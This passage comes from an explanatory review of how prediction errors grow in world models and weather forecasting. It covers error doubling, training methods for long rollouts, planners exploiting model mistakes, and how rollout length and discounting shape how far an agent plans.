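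As Lorenz (1975) later pointed out, the theory guarantees that predictability will decay but doesn't determine how quickly errors double. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace the familiar two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 study by Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled in five days in an early computer model of the atmosphere.

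If errors double at a constant rate, there is no final limit on how far ahead a forecast can reach. Each tenfold improvement in measurement adds the same number of days, so a forecaster with good enough instruments could keep extending the forecast.

### Lorenz's case for a ceiling

In 1969 Lorenz argued that there is a final limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted. His 1963 equations couldn't establish this limit because, as an article in Physics Today explains, they don't describe how flows of different sizes interact. In the atmosphere, small features change faster than large ones, so errors in them double faster and then spread to larger features.

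Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes four days to spread from features 1,000 km across to the global weather pattern. It takes two days to spread from 500 km to 1,000 km, one day from 250 km to 500 km, and so on, with the time halving at each smaller scale. Forecasters who observe everything down to 1,000 km get four days of useful predictions. Observing down to 500 km gives them six days and down to 250 km gives them seven, but no amount of finer detail will get them to eight.

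The ceiling exists only because each smaller scale adds less time than the one before. If every halving added four days, forecasts could be extended without limit. Whether the added time shrinks depends on how the flow's energy is divided among large and small features, and critics have questioned the division Lorenz chose. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* describes his theory as widely accepted but his model as less so, mainly because it combines equations for two-dimensional flow with an energy distribution that doesn't suit them.

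Detailed simulations give similar limits. According to Vonich and Hakim's review of earlier work, cutting initial errors to a tenth of today's would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. In simulations that start from almost identical states, the differences level off after about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics.

The smallest scales are not yet the main problem for weather forecasters. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, cite an estimate that rapid growth from small scales dominates only when initial errors are about a tenth of their present size. Above that, errors that already span large areas matter more. Durran and Gingrich (2014) likewise suggest that large-scale errors may often be what limits regional forecasts. So better measurements should still extend forecasts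 by several days, with diminishing returns later.

### Weather models that learn from data

Machine-learned weather models are a good test of these ideas. They work much like the robot's world model, except that their predictions don't depend on actions. A neural network learns from about 40 years of reconstructed global weather to predict the weather 6 to 24 hours ahead, then takes its own prediction as the next input. Several of these models now beat the best physics-based forecasts on common measures of accuracy.

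Vonich and Hakim used one of them, Google DeepMind's GraphCast, to challenge the two-week limit. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state so that the forecast better fit the weather that followed. This cut the error after ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. In 61 forecasts fitted to 32 days of weather, predictions of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days by a standard measure. They conclude that the large-scale atmosphere is predictable for at least 30 days, and that fast-growing errors at small scales may have little effect on it.

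No forecaster could have made these predictions, because finding the starting states required knowing the outcome. The paper acknowledges this and claims only that such states exist. It is harder to tell whether the adjusted states are closer to the real atmosphere or merely lead GraphCast to the right forecast. Each state contains roughly ten million numbers, so many different adjustments could produce the right forecast without making the state more accurate.

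To check, the researchers put the adjusted starting states into Pangu-Weather, a model with a different design. At four days, the error fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. The test put Pangu-Weather at some disadvantage because it could take in only part of the adjusted information. Still, the researchers' earlier study of a single heatwave had found similar gains in both models, and the larger sample did not. The adjustments themselves were realistic in some respects. They were about the size of typical measurement errors and formed a plausible large-scale pattern, a stronger tropical circulation. Some of the improvement probably comes from a better starting state, but the experiment can't show how much of the 30 days reflects the predictability of the atmosphere itself.

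Selz and Craig tested whether GraphCast and five other learned models reproduce the error growth that is supposed to cause the limit. They compared the models with ICON, a physics-based model, on a day with strong storms over North America. They ran five forecasts per model from starting states that differed by only 0.1% of the usual uncertainty. In ICON, the differences grew rapidly around the storms and then spread. None of the learned models reproduced this in a physically consistent way. Some had no rapid early growth, and in others it came from numerical noise, which for some models depended on whether the researchers used a graphics card or an ordinary processor.

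Newer models produce a range of possible forecasts by design, and they do somewhat better. In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) ran 50 forecasts with each of four such models from the same date. In all four, the differences between forecasts moved to larger scales over five days, as they should. At scales of about 400 km, however, the spread between NeuralGCM-ENS forecasts started at less than a tenth of that of the physics-based forecasts and remained smaller. The other three models started with about as much spread as the physics-based model, so their spread did not grow rapidly at that scale.

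Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) that learned models forecast so well because they lack this error growth. The training data leave out small, fast processes such as individual clouds. A network can learn the average effect of these processes on the larger weather without simulating them, so it avoids the errors that simulating them would magnify.

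They tested this on equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, training 12 networks of the same design on data that varied in completeness. The network with the least complete data, which covered only the slow variables at widely spaced times, had a Lyapunov exponent about an eighth of the true system's. The network with complete data reproduced the true error growth fairly well, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

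Results from Pangu-Weather point the same way, though less clearly. It comes in four versions, which predict 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for 2.0 days, and small differences grew much faster in the 1-hour version. But the 1-hour version runs 24 times for each day of forecast and adds some error every time, which alone could explain much of its poor performance. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also warn that the 1-hour version generates small-scale variation that the real data barely contain.

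If they are right, GraphCast can't be used to determine how predictable the atmosphere is, because the model has learned a calmer version of the atmosphere. Vonich and Hakim reply in effect that their forecasts matched the real weather, so the calmer version may be correct at large scales. Their reply works only if the adjusted starting states are real improvements, and their test on Pangu-Weather only partly supports that.

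The experiment with slow and fast variables complicates Premise 2, whoever is right about the atmosphere. More complete data can make a model more faithful and still reduce how far ahead it can usefully forecast, while a coarser model can predict further. The robot might be able to forecast how busy a district will be this evening but not where any car will be in ten minutes. Designers can therefore lengthen a horizon by choosing what to predict as well as by predicting it more accurately.

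### Ignorance and chance

Some uncertainty comes from ignorance, and more data can remove it. After trying the shortcut 1,000 times, the robot will have a good idea of how often roadworks close it, but it still won't know whether the street is open this morning. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty *reducible* and the second *irreducible*.

Irreducible randomness limits how small ε can be. If chance moves the robot by 0.001 blocks at every step, no model can predict its position with a smaller one-step error. By the worst-case formula, the reliable prediction horizon is then at most 48 steps for L = 1.1 and 1,000 steps for L = 1.

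Whether uncertainty is irreducible depends partly on what the agent can observe. For every trajectory in their experiments, Lambert and colleagues drew new numbers that determined how each action affected the state. More training data of the same kind would not have helped, because other trajectories couldn't reveal those numbers. When the researchers set the actions to zero, the predictions became about 100 times more accurate. A model with memory might have inferred the numbers from the first few steps of a trajectory. In chaotic systems, better instruments can also reduce the uncertainty, though in Lorenz's account only up to a point.

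An agent can sometimes plan further ahead than it can predict individual outcomes. Asadi and colleagues' bound compares probability distributions, so a model that gives a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has no error, however many steps ahead it predicts. The perfect model that justified the full evaluation horizon in Jiang and colleagues' analysis also gives only probabilities. A delivery robot whose model has the right closure rate for each street can compare two month-long schedules without predicting which streets will close on which days.

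Looking further ahead is still pointless once an action's effects have faded. If two weeks of traffic wipe out any difference between turning left and turning right today, looking beyond those two weeks can't change the choice.

A more accurate model therefore generally justifies a longer horizon, as in Premise 2, but how much longer depends on how prediction errors grow. If errors multiply, each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds a fixed number of steps. If they only add up, the horizon grows in proportion to accuracy. If they die away, even a mediocre model may justify planning as far as the objective reaches. Chance or fast small-scale errors can also limit how far ahead particular events can be forecast, however accurate the model. One agent may face all of these at once. A better model might let the robot plan its battery use for a year but its route through traffic for only a few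 more minutes, and it might improve forecasts of people's decisions even less.

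## What better training methods and more data have done to long predictions

Premise 3 holds only if world models get better at long predictions that depend on the agent's own actions. If errors multiply, reducing the one-step error extends accurate prediction by only a few steps, but training can also change how a model handles its own earlier mistakes. Several methods do this, and they have made long predictions much better for actions like those in the training data. There is less evidence that the models can predict the effects of unfamiliar actions, or that they stay accurate when a planner uses them to search for the plan with the best predicted outcome.

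### Why a good one-step model fails on its own outputs

World models are usually trained on pairs of consecutive true states. The delivery robot's log might give its position at 10:00, the action it took and its position at 10:01. Training reduces the model's average error in predicting the second position from the first position and the action. In a rollout, though, if the model predicts that the robot will end up slightly inside a wall, it must then predict what a robot inside a wall does next. The log contains no such case, so the next prediction could be almost anything.

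*Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Talvitie, 2017) shows this happening in a small video game called Shooter. The player moves a spaceship along the bottom of the screen and fires at three targets, each with a bullseye that slides back and forth. The model predicts each pixel from nearby pixels in the current image. One image doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the model can't reliably predict the bullseyes, although it can predict everything else perfectly.

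The agent could still score by hitting the rest of the target, but the misplaced bullseyes produced an image that never occurs in the real game. The model had never trained on such an image, so it made more mistakes in the next one, and after a few steps it predicted that the targets themselves would disappear. The model was useless for planning, even though no model of its type could have had a lower one-step error.

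Another model of the same type made the same mistakes on real images but still gave reasonable predictions when its input was flawed, so its rollouts remained useful. One-step error doesn't reflect this difference between the two models because it measures only predictions from real images.

### Training on the model's own predictions

Talvitie's remedy is to run the game and the model side by side, with the same starting state and the same actions. After a few steps, the game is in state s, while the model has drifted to a different state z. The next action moves the game to s′. Self-correcting training teaches the model to predict s′ from z, rather than from s as in ordinary training, so it learns to recover from the kinds of mistakes it makes.

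For worlds without randomness, Talvitie proves that this is a better guide to planning than one-step accuracy. The proof covers planners that test each action by simulating later actions chosen without regard to what happens along the way. The error in the reward such a planner predicts has three upper limits, in increasing order:

limit from multi-step error ≤ limit from self-correction error ≤ limit from one-step error

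The last is the loosest because it assumes that a model never recovers from a wrong state. That assumption makes each mistake count up to 1/(1−γ) times as much, or 100 times at γ = 0.99.

Self-correcting training fails when events are random. Suppose a coin lands once and then stays as it fell. A perfect model simulates tails half the time, and in half of those cases the real coin shows heads. The training would then penalise the model for correctly predicting that a coin showing tails will stay that way. The delivery robot would have the same problem with traffic, because its model could simulate a plausible afternoon that differs from the one that happened.

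In the Shooter experiment, the planner ran 50 random simulations of 15 steps at every move. Self-correcting training led to a good policy, while ordinary training failed. When the bullseyes stood still, so that a perfect model was possible, ordinary training did better because self-correcting training was slowed by still having to learn from flawed images.

These results came from a separate model for each step of the rollout. When Talvitie used one model for all the steps, performance fell as the training rollouts grew towards 15 steps. If the targets have vanished from the model's predicted image, training the model to correct that image teaches it that targets can appear out of nowhere. It then makes new mistakes in the next round of training images and learns from those too.

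### Scoring several steps at once

Another remedy judges the model on a whole rollout. The model starts from a true state, predicts h steps by reusing its own outputs, and receives the score

loss = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + αₕeₕ

where eⱼ is the squared error of the prediction j steps ahead and the weights α add up to 1. Ordinary training is the case α₁ = 1. The training algorithm then works backwards through the entire rollout, so it takes into account that changing the model also changes its later inputs. Talvitie's method treats those inputs as fixed.

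Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, tested this loss with equal weights on simulated control tasks. The planning horizon was at least 50 steps, but training over 3 to 5 steps gave the best results. With longer training rollouts, prediction error kept falling, but reward eventually fell too on two tasks, spinning an object with a finger and catching a ball in a cup. This shows that a model can become better at multi-step prediction and worse for planning. It doesn't show that planning far ahead was the problem, because the planning horizon was the same throughout.

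In *A Multi-step Loss Function for Robust Learning of the Dynamics* (2024), Benechehab, Thomas and colleagues suspect that the equal weights explain why only short training rollouts helped. Errors at distant steps are usually the largest, so they can dominate the total when every step has the same weight.

They also use a simple example to show why a later observation can help when measurements are noisy. Suppose a battery keeps a fixed fraction θ of its charge each minute. It starts at 1 and θ is 0.9, but the charge meter reads 0.05 too high. After one minute the meter shows 0.95, so the estimate of θ is also 0.95. After two minutes it shows 0.86 instead of 0.81, so the estimate is the square root of 0.86, or about 0.927. The same measurement error now causes about half as much error in the estimate.

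The two-step estimate has this advantage only when θ is above about 0.5, because otherwise too little charge is left after two minutes. It also becomes biased when the noise is large. In simulations, giving the two steps equal weight reduced the variance without adding noticeable bias. In tests on a range of control tasks, the weighted loss improved predictions most when the data were noisy, while one-step training remained a strong choice in deterministic tasks without noise.

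### Predicting a distant state directly

A model can also predict the final state directly from the current state and a whole list of actions, without feeding back its predictions. This stops errors from passing through intermediate predictions, but it makes learning harder. To predict where ten turns will take the robot, for example, the model has to compute the combined effect of all ten at once.

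Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, compared the two approaches on the text games ScienceWorld and Jericho and on CEO-Bench, a text-based simulation of a company. To compare prediction distances fairly, they had the models predict the same observations from earlier and earlier starting points.

The researchers also built a third kind of model, which first summarises the history as a list of facts. It then writes down, in a single pass, what each planned action would change. Ordinary code applies these edits to the list, so any fact that no action affects stays the same. The table compares this model with a recursive one and a direct one that both work from the raw history.

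| World and measure | Steps ahead | Recursive | Direct | Edits to a list of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEO-Bench, accuracy score | 1 | 92.5 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| | 10 | 70.3 | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| ScienceWorld, accuracy of predicted facts | 1 | 94.5 | 97.0 | 96.4 |
| | 10 | 73.7 | 79.6 | 89.4 |
| Jericho, error in predicted game score (lower is better) | 1 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 1.28 |
| | 20 | 4.69 | 3.07 | 2.20 |

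In Jericho, the editing model's error was six times the recursive model's at one step but less than half the recursive model's at twenty steps, so choosing between them by one-step error would have meant picking the less accurate model for long predictions.

Avoiding recursion accounts for only part of these gains, because the editing model also had the summary and extra training. In ScienceWorld, a recursive model that used a summary scored 85.4 at ten steps, so most of the improvement from 73.7 to 89.4 didn't require giving up recursion. On CEO-Bench, the summary alone helped much less, raising the score from 70.3 to 72.2. When Wang and colleagues gave both kinds of model the same training on CEO-Bench, the editing model led by an average of 2.3 points at one stage of training and 3.1 at a later one.

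They also put a false fact into the summary, that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week. The recursive model lost between 8 and 14 points at every distance from one step to ten, while the editing model lost 1.7 on average. The recursive model's loss didn't grow steadily with distance. The editing model also lost 5 fewer points at one step, before either model had fed anything back, so some of its robustness must have another source. Training is a likely one, since an earlier version of the editing model lost 5.4 points on average.

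### A robot model over 100 steps

In *Efficient VLA Reinforcement Learning via Subchunk Rollouts in Latent World Models*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested longer rollouts on simulated robot-arm tasks. Their model is *latent*, meaning it predicts a compact code for the camera images rather than the images themselves. Each prediction covers five actions, so the model reaches 100 steps in 20 predictions and has fewer chances to carry an error into the next prediction.

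The researchers trained the same network in three ways. The first used one-step training on true states. The second fed predictions back into the network during training and scored only the last prediction in each short window. The third also fed predictions back but scored every prediction in the window, which gave the model more to learn from as its inputs gradually changed from real codes to predicted ones. The researchers then replayed the actions from ten recordings held out of training and compared the predicted images with the real ones.

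| Training method | Image match after 100 steps | Task success after training a policy in the model |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
| Predictions fed back, last one scored | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| Predictions fed back, all scored | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

The image scores are in decibels, and a score 10 decibels higher means a tenth of the squared pixel error. After 100 steps, the third method's squared error was therefore about a ninth of that from one-step training. Better long predictions also came with better behaviour here. The original robot policy succeeded 52.0% of the time, and practice in the best model raised this to 71.2%.

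However, the policy's simulated practice runs lasted only 50 steps, not the full 100. Early in training, most runs began near the end of a task so that the policy had time to succeed. The policy could also make only limited corrections to the original robot's movements, which kept it fairly close to behaviour the model had been trained on.

### How much comes from data

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that the diversity of physical experience in the training data limits how well a system can generalise. Better designs and more computing power would only help it approach that limit faster. If this is right, the type of data matters a great deal for Premise 3. Internet video is plentiful, but it mostly shows how the world looks. A film of a busy street doesn't show what would have happened if a delivery robot had turned left, and it gives no direct measurement of forces or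 friction. Recordings that pair actions with their results are much scarcer.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* describes a mistake that shows how much predictions can depend on information about actions. The model had to predict where a dot would be after five moves, but the first version of the software gave it only one of the five. Training soon stalled. The corrected version supplied all five moves and fixed the scaling of the images and actions. With the same data and amount of training, the prediction error fell by a factor of 36.

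Training on a particular world can also matter more than general ability. In ScienceWorld, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a general language model not specifically trained on the game, had an average accuracy of 76.4. Even the plain recursive model, which was trained on the game, reached 83.3. On CEO-Bench the two were nearly equal, at 80.2 and 81.1. GPT-5.2 is no longer a leading model, and a newer one might do better.

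All these experiments mainly compare training methods on a fixed set of data. They support the claim that better methods can extend predictions, but they provide little evidence about how many steps ten times as much data or a much larger network would add.

### Lifelike predictions and the effects of actions

According to *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, video generators still struggle with physical laws and unfamiliar situations even as their images improve. Tests with robots also show that a realistic video doesn't always correspond to movements a robot could carry out. For example, a model might generate a convincing video of a gripper lifting a cup that the real gripper would drop.

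Realistic images may not be necessary for planning. Tang and colleagues compared their compact model with VLA-MBPO, a system trained in a large video-generating model. The system using the compact model succeeded on 71.2% of the tasks, compared with 64.4% for VLA-MBPO, and used less computing power. The systems also differ in how they train the policy, so the type of world model may not explain the whole difference.

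Text models have a similar problem. On CEO-Bench, repeating the last observation scored 90.1 at one step, only 2.4 points below the trained recursive model. Little changes in one step, so a model can score well while learning almost nothing about the effects of decisions.

Wang and colleagues tested this more directly by splitting the same company history into three futures: aggressive expansion, cost-cutting, and a control. Each model was given the actions for one future and predicted the result. The researchers measured how much closer the prediction was to the correct future than to the other two, and subtracted the score of a forecaster that wasn't given the actions. The editing model scored slightly but reliably above zero, at 0.024. The two models that worked from the raw history scored below zero, although both were reasonably accurate on the ordinary test.

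In the test, the editing model's predictions showed signs of following the actions only after the final stage of training. That stage raised average accuracy from 86.6 to 87.4, so a company that tracked only the average would hardly have noticed the change, even though an agent needs predictions that follow its actions to choose between plans. Wang and colleagues tested only predictions, so we don't yet know whether the improvement leads to better planning.

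### When a planner searches for the model's mistakes

Ordinary tests measure a model's accuracy on recorded actions, so they can miss the overfitting that occurs when a planner chooses among many candidate plans. Suppose a model is badly wrong about only one plan in 10,000. A planner that considers 10,000 plans at each decision will come across one such plan on average, and will choose it if the error makes it look better than the alternatives. The planner could then choose a misjudged plan at most of its decisions, even though the model is right about 99.99% of plans.

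Lutter and colleagues saw this in their control tasks. On the humanoid task, the planner found movements that made the simulated body float in mid-air, and none of the learned models was good enough for planning. In the ball-and-cup task, some plans relied on the ball passing through the top of the cup. But on the four simpler tasks, the best learned models earned only slightly less reward than a perfect simulator, even though the plans extended 50 or more steps ahead. The training data came from an agent at several stages of learning and included random and skilled movements, so it probably covered much of what the planner needed.

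One defence is to train several networks and average the rewards they predict for each plan. A mistake in one network then has less influence unless the others share it. With deterministic models, averaging doubled the reward on the ball-and-cup task and raised it by up to 20% on the other simple tasks.

*The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* compares three versions of a navigation model that guides a dot through two rooms. The effect of accuracy depended on how far away the goal was. The one-step errors below are relative to the error from assuming that nothing moves.

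| One-step error | Reached goals 25 steps away | Reached goals 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.829 | 78% | 80% |
| 0.410 | 84% | 14% |
| 0.116 | 94% | 26% |

The agent had 50 moves to reach the nearer goals and 150 to reach the distant ones. Better predictions helped with the nearer goals, but the least accurate version did far better on the distant ones. When the agent had only 50 moves to reach the distant goals, the two more accurate versions overshot and ended up farther from them on average than an agent that moved at random. The author suggests that the accurate models may have made the planner commit to extreme moves, but didn't test this. The versions also had different amounts of past context, which could also explain the result.

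The planner planned only 25 moves at a time and tried to end each plan as close to the goal as possible. A goal 100 steps away was far beyond the end of any plan, so the experiment didn't test whether the models could predict 100 steps ahead. The experiment does show that a better model may not help a planner that judges plans in a way poorly suited to distant goals.

A model can also fail on situations that look familiar to people. In early tests, the same author used a small copy of the rooms that was hard to tell from the original by eye. In the model's internal code, images of the copy were 25 times as far from the training images as a training image typically was from its nearest neighbour. Every version did worse than random on the copy, although the code still gave the dot's position accurately on the original images.

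The July 2026 survey *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* reviews compact codes, groups of models, self-correction and planning at several time scales, and concludes that none of them eliminates compounding error. Planning doesn't require eliminating it, however. The survey aims for models whose errors stay limited as far ahead as a planner needs to predict, and whose confidence matches their accuracy.

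When a planner exploits a model's mistakes, the most direct fix is to try its plans and train the model on the results. Talvitie's algorithm does this repeatedly, starting half of its training rollouts from situations that the latest policy reached. If the delivery robot's model wrongly predicts that the robot can cut through a building, one failed attempt supplies the missing data. But testing a month-long plan takes a month, and some plans are too dangerous to try even once. Models may therefore improve more slowly on long or risky plans than on the short tasks in these experiments.

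## Whether agents plan further when their models improve

Premise 4 is that agents will plan as far ahead as their models justify. A better world model lengthens an agent's plans only if designers choose longer simulations or a higher discount factor, or if training rewards the agent for looking further. Some recent systems simulate hundreds of steps, while others work best with a handful even when the model could support more. Simulation length is a poor measure of far-sightedness, because many agents pursue distant rewards without simulating them.

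### Practising from real states

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced MBPO (model-based policy optimization), an agent that practices in its world model. The agent acts in the real environment, stores each state it visits, and trains several neural networks on these records as a world model. It then picks stored states at random and simulates k steps from each with its current policy. A learning algorithm called SAC (soft actor-critic) uses the simulated steps to improve the policy and a value function.

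Several earlier methods simulated each task from its beginning, so they needed long rollouts to reach its later stages. With those methods, the delivery robot would have to simulate a whole afternoon to practise its last delivery. With MBPO, it can start from a logged moment just before that delivery and simulate only five minutes.

The stored states come from an older policy, however. If the robot has since learned better routes, it will now pass through different streets. A longer rollout shows more of what the new policy leads to, but it also contains more model error. The paper's Theorem 4.3 sets these two effects against each other. Let the policy shift, p, be the largest gap in any state between the probabilities that the old and new policies give to a set of actions. Let the model error, m, be the corresponding gap between the model's predictions and the world, averaged over the states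 that the new policy visits. If rewards never exceed R, the new policy's real score falls below its score in the simulations by no more than

2R [ γ^(k+1) p/(1−γ)² + γ^k p/(1−γ) + km/(1−γ) ]

The first two terms add up to γ^k p/(1−γ)². Writing h for the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), the limit becomes

2R [ h²γ^k p + hkm ]

One more simulated step lowers the first term by hγ^k p and raises the second by hm. It is therefore worth taking as long as γ^k p is greater than m. The best rollout length is the first k at which γ^k has fallen to m/p, or

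k = ln(m/p) / ln γ, rounded up.

With γ = 0.99 and a policy shift of 0.1, this gives:

| Model error | γ^k at which to stop | Best rollout length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or more | – | 0 steps |
| 0.09 | 0.9 | 11 steps |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 69 steps |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 230 steps |

A model nine times as accurate justifies simulations about 21 times as long, but it doesn't change how much weight the robot gives later rewards, because γ is 0.99 in every row. A robot that simulates 230 minutes and one that simulates none both give a parcel 100 minutes away 37% of its full weight. The better model only changes how the robot works out the parcel's value.

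The limit is also too loose to guarantee anything. Even in the last row, it allows a shortfall of about 658R, although no policy can score more than 100R. Janner and colleagues first proved a more cautious version of the limit, Theorem 4.2, which allows for the model being worse in the new policy's states than in the stored ones. In that version, each extra step adds m + 2p to the limit and subtracts at most p, so the best rollout length is always zero. They justified using the model at all by measuring how its error grew as the policy changed. With more data, the error started lower and grew more slowly.

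In practice, much shorter rollouts worked better. On Hopper, a task where a simulated one-legged robot has to hop forwards, the best schedule began with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Keeping them at one step throughout retained much of the benefit. The researchers judged the model accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on these did worse than those trained on shorter ones. At 500 steps, the simulations were too inaccurate for effective learning.

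The schedule partly fits Premise 4, since the designers lengthened the rollouts while the model was improving. But they set it in advance and stopped at 15 steps, although the model could predict 200. Planning "as far as the model justifies" can therefore mean planning over far fewer steps than the model can predict.

### Stopping where the model is uncertain

A single rollout length has to suit every situation. Suppose the delivery robot has an accurate model of the main streets but a poor one of the old town, which it has rarely visited. Its rollouts might have to stop at five minutes to be reliable in the old town, even though the model could support longer ones on the main streets.

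Designers can instead end each rollout where the model becomes unreliable. To find that point, they train several networks on the same data and compare their predictions. The predictions tend to be similar for situations that the data cover well and to differ for rare ones, so designers end the rollout when the differences are large. Several earlier systems combined this rule with a low cap on rollout length.

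*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) presents NEUBAY, an agent that removes the cap. NEUBAY learns from a fixed set of recordings, without acting in the real environment during training. Its world model consists of 100 networks. For every state and action in the recordings, the algorithm measures how widely the networks' predictions spread, then uses the largest spread as its cutoff. Each rollout starts from a recorded moment, follows one randomly chosen network, and ends when the spread exceeds the cutoff or the task runs out of time.

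The networks also use layer normalization, which rescales their internal signals to limit how much one step can change the predicted state. Without it, predictions in one test began to explode after about ten steps.

The rollouts were very long by the standards of the field. In 21 of the 23 tasks that lasted up to 1,000 steps, the longest rollouts ran for 256 to 1,000 steps. The 75th-percentile length was between 64 and 512 steps. Cutting rollouts off earlier sharply lowered scores. On 12 simulated walking and running tasks, the average score fell from 80.1 with the usual cutoff to 22.5 when the researchers lowered the cutoff to a level of disagreement that one in ten recorded steps exceeded.

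Long rollouts helped because they kept the value function from becoming too optimistic. Suppose the delivery robot learns only from last year's logs, which contain no trip across the river. Its value function might rate the far bank 20 parcels too high. The robot can't go there to discover the mistake, so its policy learns to head for the river. With one-step rollouts at γ = 0.99, the state one minute from the bank is then overrated by 19.8 parcels, the state before it by nearly as much, and so on.

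A rollout of H steps replaces much of this with simulated rewards. The value function then estimates only the rewards after the last simulated state. That estimate is weighted by γ^H, so its error shrinks by the same factor. At γ = 0.99, an error of 20 parcels becomes 10.5 after 64 steps and about 0.1 after 512. The simulated rewards also contain errors, but Ni and colleagues found that these were smaller than the value function's errors, as long as the rollouts stopped where the networks disagreed.

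NEUBAY shows that rollouts of hundreds of steps can be useful with current models, and that a designer can base their length on the model's confidence. As the data improved, such an agent would simulate further without anyone choosing a new length. But the discount factor is a fixed part of the problem, as in MBPO, so longer rollouts improve the agent's estimate of future rewards without changing how much it values them.

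NEUBAY set new records on 7 of 33 datasets, but its average score on each of the four groups of tasks was below that of the best competing method. It did worst on AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze and earns a reward only at the end. It averaged 28.8 there, compared with 64.9 for the best rival with a world model, even though looking far ahead seems most obviously useful in this group. The researchers attribute the failure to narrow data, physical contacts that are hard to model, and rare rewards. They also chose two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real environment, which is common in this kind of research but wouldn't be possible for a team that had only recordings.

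### When the agent searches before every move

The best rollout length in *HaM-World* ranged from only 6 to 14 steps across its four test tasks, but the effect of longer rollouts varied widely. When the task was to spin an object with a finger, six-step rollouts scored 254 and 20-step rollouts scored 36. When the task was to swing up a pole attached to a cart, 12 steps worked best, and 20 still did slightly better than six.

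These results don't contradict NEUBAY's, because the two agents use simulations differently. NEUBAY simulates during training to improve a policy. The planner in *HaM-World* simulates before each move to choose a sequence of actions, so it can pick one because the model overestimates its value. Its rollouts also have a fixed length, so they continue however uncertain the model's predictions are. And it tests the same number of sequences at every length, although a 20-step sequence involves more than three times as many choices as a six-step one. Some of the harm from longer rollouts may therefore come from testing a smaller share of the possible sequences.

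The planner has little need to look further because it plans again after every action and adds a value function to the end of each rollout. With its γ of 0.99, about 94% of the weight on future rewards lies beyond the sixth step, where the value function estimates them. Extending the rollout to 20 steps reduces this share only to about 82%.

A planner also doesn't need correct scores, as long as it ranks the options correctly. If the model misjudges every plan by at most 1 parcel, the planner's choice can be at most 2 parcels worse than the best plan. *HaM-World* tested this ranking by giving its model and that of TD-MPC2, the rival planning agent, the same 64 action sequences in each of 600 situations. Its model ranked the truly best sequence first 33% of the time, compared with 15% for TD-MPC2's.

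Yet its advantage was in predictions a few steps ahead, and its predictions 20 steps ahead had larger errors than TD-MPC2's on all four tasks. The comparison is rough because each model's error was measured in its own internal representation, but it suggests that a team can build a better agent by improving short predictions while neglecting long ones. Competition between designers may therefore lead to better models without longer rollouts.

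### Distant goals without distant simulations

None of this makes these agents short-sighted. The delivery robot with one-minute rollouts still turned towards the charger because its value function counted the later deliveries. The robot also doesn't need an accurate 40-minute prediction to reach a charger 40 minutes away, since every new rollout starts from its actual position.

An agent can also learn such values without an explicit world model. SAC, the algorithm inside MBPO, does this by learning from real experience alone. On a task with a four-legged walking robot, SAC needed 3 million steps to reach the performance that MBPO reached in 300,000. The world model reduced the amount of real experience needed, but the weight the agent gives to later rewards comes from the objective.

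Where experience is easy to gather, as in a game or a software test environment, designers may not care about that saving. They can choose a high γ and let the agent practise for longer. So an agent may already be far-sighted with a poor explicit world model, or with none. In that case, model error isn't keeping the agent short-sighted, so a better model would not remove any protection.

This method has limits. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps only 0.7% of its weight, so small errors in the value function can easily hide it. Without a model, the agent must also find a reward before it can learn what leads to it. The delivery robot might discover the benefits of occupying a second charger only after doing so by accident, whereas with a good world model it could predict them in advance.

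### What competence at long goals implies

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that intelligent behaviour could arise without an internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this idea by proving that an agent that is good at a wide enough range of multi-stage goals must have learned to predict its environment, whether or not anyone gave it a world model.

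A goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. For example, "collect the parcel, charge, then deliver" has a depth of three. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

The proof recovers the agent's knowledge by giving it choices. To learn how often the robot expects the shortcut to be open, an observer gives it a goal that it can achieve either by finding the shortcut open on at most five of its next ten attempts or by finding it open on six or more. The robot's first action commits it to one of these options, and a capable robot will choose the more likely one. The observer then moves the dividing line until the robot's choice changes. If the shortcut is open two thirds of the time, this happens when the line is at about seven. By giving the agent many such choices,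 the observer can build a complete world model from its behaviour alone.

Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a certain state. If the agent can handle goals up to depth n, its behaviour reveals P with an error of at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) )

For the shortcut, with P = 2/3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 22 percentage points at depth 11, 7 at depth 101 and 2 at depth 1,001. Even a robot that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one at depth 1,001 must have an estimate within 7 points. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, the average error of the recovered model fell at the same rate, in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions.

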